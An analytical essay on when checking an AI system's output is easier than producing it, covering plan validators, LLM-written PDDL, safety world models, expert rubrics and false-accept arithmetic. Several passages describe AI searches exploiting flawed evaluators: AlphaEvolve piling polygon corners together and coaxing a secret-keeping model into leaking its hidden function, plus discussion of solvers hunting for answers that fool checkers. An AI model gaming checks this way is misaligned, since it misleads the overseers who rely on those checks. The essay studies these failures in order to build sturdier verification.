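The audited checkers examined code, numbers and formal proofs, which a computer can read in full. A computer can also read a plan for acting in the world, but not the consequences of carrying it out. The checker then needs a model that predicts those consequences, or somebody has to try the plan. Sceptics think a model good enough to judge any plan must contain as much knowledge as the solver uses to make one. This is easiest to test in automated planning, where researchers work with worlds small enough to write down.

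### Checking a delivery plan

Planning researchers describe tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file, called the domain, lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A second file gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate the language with a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. A simple version needs three actions:

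| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The truck and the package are in the same city | The package is in the truck and no longer in the city |
| Drive | A road connects the truck's city to the next one | The truck is in the next city and no longer in the first |
| Unload | The package is in the truck | The package is in the truck's city and no longer in the truck |

Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, a road connects Paris to London, and the goal is to get the package to London. To check the plan "load, drive, unload", a program keeps a list of what is currently true and updates it after each action. Loading is possible because the truck and the package are in the same city, and driving is possible because of the road. Unloading then puts the package in London, which meets the goal. The program rejects "drive, load, unload" at the second step, because the truck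 is in London and the package is still in Paris. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a checker of this kind, which reads each action, tests its preconditions against the current state and tests the goal at the end.

Checking a plan takes one pass through it, however hard the plan was to find. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps, and VAL, a standard validation program, confirmed it this way.

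*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) builds on this asymmetry. It proposes a system in which a language model suggests a plan, which outside checkers called critics then examine. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether it meets every precondition or stays within a budget. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess qualities such as style. When a critic finds a problem, the model receives that feedback and tries again. The system returns a plan only after it passes every hard critic.

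The researchers wanted outside critics because GPT-4 had been no better at checking solutions to a colouring puzzle than at finding them, and had rejected some of its own correct answers. With VAL as the critic, the model's success rate in Blocks World, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, reached 82 per cent within 15 rounds, compared with about 35 per cent for GPT-4 alone. In a delivery domain, success reached 70 per cent. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions in Blocks World, success reached only about 10 per cent. VAL works equally well with any names, but the model seldom proposed a plan worth correcting.

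The first half of the paper's title is now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models 360 fresh planning tasks written in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when all the names were replaced by random strings.

In these tests, the solver and the checker used the same description of a small world, so they had equal knowledge of it, and the solver's extra work was searching for a plan. This supports the optimists on the amount of work but leaves open where the description comes from. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a verifier can take substantial effort to build, but say of the alternative that "someone has to write that simulator too". They want a language model to draft the description and human experts to correct it, once for each domain, after which the checker can check any number of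 plans.

### Models that write the description

Since few people can write PDDL, several groups have tested whether language models can produce it from ordinary prose. Translating only the goal is fairly easy. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and the best translated 96 per cent. All three researchers work for Filuta AI, a company in the field.

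A model that also has to describe the starting situation can produce a file that works but describes a different task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, supplied the list of actions and asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the rest. On tasks that involved time or quantities, 73 per cent of its files passed every automatic check, which included finding a valid plan, but only 7 per cent matched the reference file. One task can have several correct descriptions, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error. Rosa and colleagues therefore read 24 files from across their tests and judged 17 faithful to the prose description. A language model used as a critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

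Some omissions cause errors that help locate them. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem whose author leaves out the road between two places. The planning program finds no plan, and its report leads the model to the missing road. But suppose the author leaves out the rule that the truck and the package must be in the same city for loading. The checker will then accept a plan in which the truck drives to London, loads a package that is in Paris and unloads it in London. Every plan that worked with the rule still works without it, so no error message appears.

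Language models often make mistakes of this second kind. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 models to write the actions for 101 domains from general descriptions that didn't spell out the preconditions or effects. Without a chance to correct errors, the best model scored below 60 per cent on both preconditions and effects, and most errors were missing preconditions or effects. When a model was used to find the mistakes, its verdicts barely agreed with people's, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

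Newer systems do much better. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write both files, run a planning program on them and revise them up to a limit. A separate program then carried out the resulting plans under the true rules, which the model never saw. The plans worked for 95 of 106 problems (89.6 per cent), compared with at most 45.3 per cent for earlier description-writing methods and up to 74.5 per cent for models that planned directly in prose.

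In nine of the other 11 problems, the final plan was valid under the model's description but failed under the true rules. This is a false accept rate of about 9 per cent across the 104 problems that produced a plan, though one or two of these failures may have come from the step that translated plans into the test program's vocabulary. With a weaker model, Gemma 4, the rate was 32 per cent.

One test domain had a robot arm moving coloured rings between pegs. Models often wrote rules that let the arm take a ring from underneath another one, which the prose didn't explicitly forbid. Adding a second model to check the plans for physical impossibilities raised success on these problems from 40 to 93 per cent. Asking the model for a plan directly worked on 97 per cent of them, so it could evidently account for rings blocking one another even when the checker it wrote lacked that rule. Direct planning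 failed on problems with more than 100 objects, whereas planning with the rules the model wrote still worked on the largest.

*SPAR* (2025), on planning for drones, describes a test for both kinds of error in a written domain. The researchers run plans from the new domain in a trusted one to expose false accepts, and plans from the trusted domain in the new one to expose false rejects. The test requires a trusted domain, which somebody can supply for a game or puzzle.

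### Conditions that nobody lists

In the table for the delivery truck, a road is enough for driving from one city to another. But there is sea between Paris and London, so the driver needs a place on a train or ferry, as well as fuel, a valid licence and customs papers. Even if someone added these conditions, the trip could still fail because the port was on strike or the tunnel was closed.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper on reasoning with incomplete knowledge, he considered using a rowing boat to cross a river. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and however many requirements someone lists, another can be added. McCarthy proposed that a reasoner should assume the boat will work unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. People plan this way, and they can drop the assumption when they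 see a hole in the boat.

A checker built on the same assumption accepts every plan that fails for an unlisted reason, while one that demanded proof that nothing could go wrong would reject every plan. Jackson and Zave's formula for requirements has the same problem, because its statement of knowledge about the world has to include whatever might matter. The qualification problem is the main reason why open-world tasks, where nobody can list the relevant facts, side effects and success criteria in advance, are so hard to check by rule.

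The solver faces the problem too, but a driver who makes the journey every week needs to know only one route that works, while a checker has to judge any route.

### When simulated success does not carry over

Engineers can write a simulator that calculates what happens from physics instead of listing rules for each action. The simulator still leaves things out, and robotics researchers have measured how much its results differ from reality. In 2018 OpenAI described a robot-hand controller trained entirely in simulation. The hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another until it dropped the block or had succeeded 50 times. The median number of successes was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand with the same kind of information about the block's position. A checker that passed any controller with at least 40 simulated successes would have accepted one that usually failed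 the same test on the real hand.

The researchers didn't know the exact friction, weights and motor strengths of the real hand, so they trained the controller in many simulations, each with different values. When they left out this variation, the median on the real hand was 0. With it, they needed only a range for each value, which is easier to supply than the exact value, but the variation couldn't cover effects missing from the simulator. Robotics has advanced a lot since 2018, so the figures illustrate the gap but don't measure its present size.

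A simulator is also a weaker check on a controller trained in it, because reinforcement learning rewards the controller for exploiting flaws in the simulated physics.

### Guarantees about a modelled world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure that users or attackers later find. They propose an approach centred on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

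For a warehouse robot, the specification might limit the probability of hitting a person in a year. The world model would cover the robot's motors, the floor and the people, and the verifier would calculate whether the controller stays within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

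They consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle, and give three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. If ε is one in ten thousand, it is about 90 per cent. Justifying the value of ε also requires knowledge of how the model fails.

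Their second reply is that AI systems would be most dangerous if they could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require them to predict the world well. If systems can do that, accurate models of the world are possible. The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes those assumptions visible.

The third reply is a convincing reason to write the model down, but writing it down doesn't make it right. The second reply shows that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could read or audit the model that makes the predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to interpret, and suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead. The robot's controller would then have to be safe whatever a person nearby might do.

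With this method, a checker can need less knowledge than the solver. An engineer who knows only how fast people can move can require the robot to stop whenever someone could reach it before it brakes, but to work efficiently among people, the solver has to predict where they will go. The checker will reject many plans that would have been safe. The method also needs a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague, with borderline cases on which people disagree.

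### What a capable solver must know

The second reply is that a capable solver must have a good model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They show that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

Their proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent must push it 100 times, and its first action commits it to achieving either "it opens at most k times" or "it opens more than k times". A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. If an observer raises k one step at a time, the agent will switch at about 70, which reveals the probability that the door opens. The observer can repeat this for every action in every situation without looking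 inside the agent.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
- The agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

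If P is the true probability that an action has a particular result, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 7 percentage points of the truth. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often, but it is much less informative for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the same agent's choices guarantee only that the estimate lies between 0 and about 6 in 1,000. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the accident is possible, which is the kind of fact a safety checker needs.

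Richens and colleagues also show that nothing about the environment can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, although the model recovered from random choices is less accurate. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), every imperfect agent has some combined goal on which no useful guarantee holds. Competence on a limited set of goals implies accurate knowledge of only the matching parts of the environment.

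The theorem supports the sceptics' claim that solving and checking take the same knowledge, but only for general solvers. An agent that can reach many distant goals already knows what a checker needs to predict the common effects of the agent's plans. Richens and colleagues also note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find good plans for any well-defined goal. The solver and the checker then have the same information, as in PDDL planning, and again differ in that the solver must search. An agent built for one task may need to know much less, like the driver who knows only one route.

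Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from a capable agent and using it to make the agent safer, for example by checking its plans. People would not have to write the model themselves, but the checker would share the agent's mistakes, just as a test oracle derived from a program shares the program's bugs. The theorem also assumes that the agent tries to achieve every goal it receives, so a model extracted from an agent that doesn't could be wrong.

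### Letting the world do the checking

A real trial needs no model of the world, because its consequences actually happen, including those nobody thought of. Trials work well when they are quick and cheap and their effects are easy to undo. For example, a company can show a new version of a web page to one visitor in a hundred and withdraw it an hour later if sales fall.

Other trials take far too long, as with Wei's example of a new diet. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show, by driving alone, that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven at the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate, the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average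 of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

If the cars were unsafe, people would die during the test. A good result applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, and changes to the cars' software could make the earlier miles a poor guide to their safety.

A trial removes the need to predict what will happen, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success. The web page test measures sales, so it will pass a page that sells more by misleading customers unless somebody also counts complaints. A trial finds unexpected effects only if somebody is looking in the right place or the effects are too large to miss.

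### Rubrics written by experts

Developers can ask experts to write down what a good answer contains when nobody can safely try the answer out, as with medical advice. In 2025 Rahul Arora, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests language models on 5,000 conversations about health. Together, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, or marking schemes, one for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and each is worth a positive or negative number of points.

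If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, give 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting home remedies first. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but suggests home remedies first earns 2 of the 15 available points, or 13 per cent. The rubric applies only to that conversation, so the effort of writing rubrics grows with the number of conversations, whereas one sorting checker works on every list.

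A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The researchers compared its decisions with those of physicians on a smaller set of 34 criteria. It scored about 0.71 out of 1 on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. In five of the benchmark's seven areas, though, it agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did. Much of the remaining error therefore reflects disagreement among the experts, which a better grader couldn't remove.

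HealthBench also gives the optimists some evidence that physicians can specify better answers than they produce themselves in the time they have. Answers that physicians wrote without AI scored well below those of the best models. Part of the difference is probably length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

### When reasonable judges differ

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input settles. The shortfall from 100 per cent is the sum of two gaps. Supplying the missing facts closes the resolvable gap. For example, two physicians can disagree because the conversation leaves out the patient's age or test results. No further information can close the subjective gap, because the right output depends on the reader or on matters of taste.

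Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the resolvable gap and the subjective gap are both zero, as in arithmetic. If only the resolvable gap is present, as he thinks is the case for medical diagnosis, the task is ideally verifiable, and a checker with enough information could in principle be faithful. A task with a subjective gap, such as creative writing, is unverifiable.

Ranking job applicants can be unverifiable too. Suppose three panel members, who all have the same complete facts, rank Ana, Ben and Cara from best to worst. The first ranks them Ana, Ben, Cara; the second Ben, Cara, Ana; and the third Cara, Ana, Ben. Two of the three prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer Ben to Cara, and two prefer Cara to Ana. Any ranking the checker accepts will therefore put some applicant above another whom most of the panel prefers.

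The company could let the chair decide or give the members different weights. A checker could then apply that rule faithfully, but members who disagree with the rule would still reject some rankings the checker accepts. If all three members put a fourth applicant last, a checker could still reject any ranking that places him first.

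## When an imperfect checker is enough

A checker that only rejects rankings with the fourth applicant on top would pass many bad rankings. A company could still use it to discard the worst of a thousand machine-made rankings before a person reads the rest, but it shouldn't hire directly from the first ranking that passes. Optimists and sceptics often require different degrees of faithfulness because they have different uses like these in mind.

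### Sending unclear work back

Christiano argues that a checker doesn't have to be perfect, because a client can send unclear work back. In the comments under Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives the example of a client who wants a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Almost no mathematicians expect it to stop, but the client could run it for years without learning whether it halts. Christiano would say "try again", since programs that clearly halt are easy to write.

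This works only if the solver can produce a right answer that the client can recognise. With the largest coin-flip graphs, asking again brings another graph that nobody can check. One commenter's example is the product of two large primes, which is easy to produce but hard to recognise. But the client can refuse any number that comes without its two primes, because the primes serve as a certificate.

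Wentworth objects that a hostile solver won't send anything that looks unclear. It will search for wrong answers that look right, or in his words "cases which will fool not only my verifier, but myself", so the client will see no reason to send the work back. Wentworth also thinks everyday experience is misleading, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check.

Christiano accepts that somebody could write a program that seems certain to run forever but actually halts. He expects that someone else could point out the trick, and that he would then no longer think the answer obvious. His method therefore needs a second person or AI system that can find the trick, and a client who can follow the explanation.

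Another commenter doubts that this is enough, since finding flaws never shows that none remain. One partial answer is to plant flaws and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds nine in ten of the planted flaws and reports no real ones, that is some evidence that the work is sound, but only to the extent that any real flaws would resemble the planted ones.

### What would count as a counterexample

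Christiano asked for an example of a real software vulnerability that people find hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect to notice such examples if they existed, because anyone who saw one would struggle to tell that it was a vulnerability. He therefore considers the lack of known examples very weak evidence that they are rare.

Christiano answered that flaws vary by degree in how hard they are for people to confirm. Some might take an hour, others ten hours or a hundred, and some might need rare expertise. People can look for these intermediate cases. He also thinks that what matters is whether a slightly superhuman AI system could find such flaws, not whether they exist.

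Christiano's version of the question is better because people can test it. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, flaws that take a hundred hours to confirm should turn up too. But his evidence is an informal look at some entries to the Underhanded C contest, which are tiny programs compared with an operating system or a bank's software.

Wentworth's evidence from juries is also weak. As another commenter notes, juries may go wrong because the court explains the criteria badly, because jurors ignore them, or because jurors try to apply them and fail. Only the last cause would support Wentworth's point, and the commenter guesses that it is the least important. Nobody in the discussion offered data.

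### How many accepted answers are right

Three rates determine how far a user can trust an answer that has passed a checker:

- p is the share of the solver's answers that are right.
- a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.
- f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, or its false-accept rate.

Suppose a solver produces 10,000 answers and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones will pass 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers are right, even though the checker classifies 98 per cent of all the answers correctly. If it accepts only 0.2 per cent of the wrong answers, about 20 of them pass, and 91 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

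In general, a share p·a of all answers are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

As tasks get harder, p falls and the checker has to be stricter. This table shows how low the false-accept rate must be for 90 per cent of accepted answers to be right, if the checker accepts every right answer:

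| Share of the solver's answers that are right | Highest tolerable false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% |

A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones. If a checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, 99 per cent of the answers it accepts are right when the solver succeeds half the time, but only 9 per cent are right when the solver succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The lenient tests that auditors found in coding benchmarks do the most harm on the tasks that models rarely solve.

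Low success rates are common in research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* (March 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that current AI tools solve about 1 to 2 per cent of the problems people try them on. Models have improved since then. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Adamczewski and Bloom's open conjectures was about 7 per cent.

If a problem has no solution, or none the solver can find, every accepted answer is wrong. Even a fairly strict checker is likely to accept a wrong answer after enough attempts. At a false-accept rate of 0.2 per cent, a thousand independent attempts have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong answer that passes. A user who keeps trying until something passes should therefore trust the result less if it took a thousand attempts than if it took two.

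### Checkers under pressure from a search

The false-accept rate depends on both the checker and the wrong answers the solver submits. Suppose the checker with a rate of 0.2 per cent has one blind spot, a kind of wrong answer that always passes. If a solver finds it and uses it for half of its answers, while still getting 2 per cent right, only about 4 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. The 91 per cent figure assumed that wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, but Wentworth objects that a strongly optimised solver will not make ordinary mistakes.

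In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. For each problem, the user writes an evaluator that scores the solutions AlphaEvolve's programs propose. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36.

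The search also found flaws in the evaluators. Tao, who worked on the project, writes in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding "exploits", answers that scored well but missed the point of the problem. For example, Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve soon put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

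Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner was the same distance from three others, as in examples mathematicians already knew, but none with four.

Tao recommends two more general precautions. An evaluator can use exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each number could have. For example, if two discs of radius 1 must not overlap, their centres must be at least 2 apart. If a computer calculates a distance of 2.0000001 with a possible error of 0.000001, the true distance could be less than 2, so a careful evaluator rejects the answer. The evaluator can also score every answer by its worst case.

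The researchers scored answers this way in the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can slide round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a series of positions along the corridor, and the evaluator calculated the largest shape that could follow them. A shape that fitted at every listed position might still cut through a wall while moving between two of them, so the evaluator counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole move. With this rule, AlphaEvolve found a sofa whose area was within 0.02 per cent of the best possible. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

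An evaluator can score every case it tests correctly and still test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those grids, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

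Language models were a particularly weak part of some evaluators. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The programs came to phrase their questions so that the model revealed the function anyway. Limiting its answers to "yes" and "no" stopped the leaks, but the model often answered harder questions wrongly.

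These reports support Wentworth's claim that a strong search will find the cases that fool a checker, even when nobody intends to deceive. They also show that people can sometimes repair a checker without knowing the answer. The researchers could see that a polygon with its corners piled together was not what Erdős meant, and they knew how rounding errors arise. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months, while the team, often working outside its own fields, needed a day or two.

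The researchers chose problems that suited AlphaEvolve, most of them with a precise numerical goal, and an exploit is easy to spot when it consists of points piled together. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a paper by other AlphaEvolve users, explains that once the checker is correct, the programs can try anything, but the mathematician still has to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

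### Accepting only what is easy to confirm

The sofa evaluator is a conservative checker, which accepts only right answers that are easy to confirm. Like Wayne's sufficient specification, it never accepts a wrong answer, though it may reject many right ones.

A mushroom gatherer can work the same way. A faithful checker for edible mushrooms would have to cover every species in the wood. A gatherer who picks only three species and leaves anything doubtful needs much less knowledge, just enough to recognise those three and the poisonous ones that resemble them.

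A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that most websites don't let visitors post HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler notation such as Markdown, which offers little beyond headings, links and bold text. This rules out many harmless pages, but the site's programmers don't have to recognise every harmful one. Like the halting checker that accepts only programs with limited loops, this method avoids a difficult judgment by narrowing what is accepted.

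If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, every answer it accepts can be trusted, however rarely the solver succeeds. But if it rejects some right answers, the solver needs more attempts. A solver with a success rate of 2 per cent needs 50 attempts on average to pass a checker that accepts every right answer, but 500 to pass one that accepts a tenth of them. A solver who knows the checker's rule can avoid most of the extra attempts. For example, if a checker accepts only programs in which every loop has a limit, programmers who know this can write all their programs that way.

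The rejected answers matter more when people want the best answer or need to judge other people's work fairly. Georgiev and colleagues also studied how often a given number of lines can pass through a given number of points. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't establish that a point lies exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a grid. But some arrangements can't exist under these restrictions, so this checker would miss any record among them.

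Sometimes no useful conservative checker exists, because the requirements conflict. A rule that never allowed reverse thrust would stop the Airbus from using it in the air, but also on the runway. Writing a checker that accepts any usable landing logic requires knowing how to tell a plane on a wet runway from one in the air, which is the knowledge that the sceptics say a checker needs.

### When a checker is worth its cost

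Even a good checker may not be worth writing. Suppose a person needs N answers, and solving each task by hand costs S. With a checker, each accepted answer costs c, which covers all the attempts and checks needed to get it. Writing the checker costs W. Doing everything by hand costs N × S, and using the checker costs W + N × c, so the checker saves money or time if

W < N(S − c).

Suppose a café manager spends three hours on each month's staff rota. A language model can propose rotas for almost nothing, but only one in 50 is correct. A program to check them against contracts, holidays and rest breaks would take ten hours to write, and would accept every correct rota and one in 500 incorrect ones. About one proposal in 46 would pass. If each takes eight seconds to produce and check, c is about six minutes, or 0.1 hours.

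| Use | N | Time saved, N(S − c) | Time to write the checker, W | Worth writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One festival | 1 | 2.9 hours | 10 hours | No |
| Monthly rota for a year | 12 | 34.8 hours | 10 hours | Yes |

By the fourth month, the program has saved more time than it took to write. For the festival, the manager could read the proposals herself instead of using a program, but 46 proposals at ten minutes each would take more than seven hours, so she would do better to write the rota by hand. If the model got four rotas in five right, she would usually need to read only one or two. Christiano's kind of delegation, in which a person judges the work, saves time only when the solver is already fairly competent.

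An answer key takes at least one full solution to write, so it is worth writing only if it will be used to check many attempts, as when a developer trains a model. But more attempts also give the model more chances to find a wrong answer that the checker accepts, so the checkers most worth writing are often the ones that must be hardest to exploit.

The condition also leaves out the time lost to mistakes. About 9 per cent of the rotas that pass the manager's program are wrong. If each wrong rota takes five hours to sort out, the average loss is about 27 minutes a month, and she still recovers the time spent on the program in the fifth month. If it takes 40 hours, the average loss is more than three and a half hours a month, which is more than the program saves, so she would never recover that time.

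Christiano's remark that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud suits work in which any single mistake is tolerable. Suppose a contractor cheats on every job and the client has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each time. Over 20 jobs, the client has an 88 per cent chance of catching the contractor at least once, and can then recheck the earlier work. This helps little if one undetected job can do irreversible harm. A contractor who expects repeated cheating to be caught may work honestly until cheating would bring the largest gain.

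If a wrong rota wasted 4,000 hours, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 70,000 before the expected losses outweighed the savings. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false-accept rate was that low, testers would have to try about 200,000 wrong answers and see the checker reject them all. Those answers would also have to resemble the ones the solver will actually submit, which is hard to arrange when the solver is searching for whatever the testers missed.
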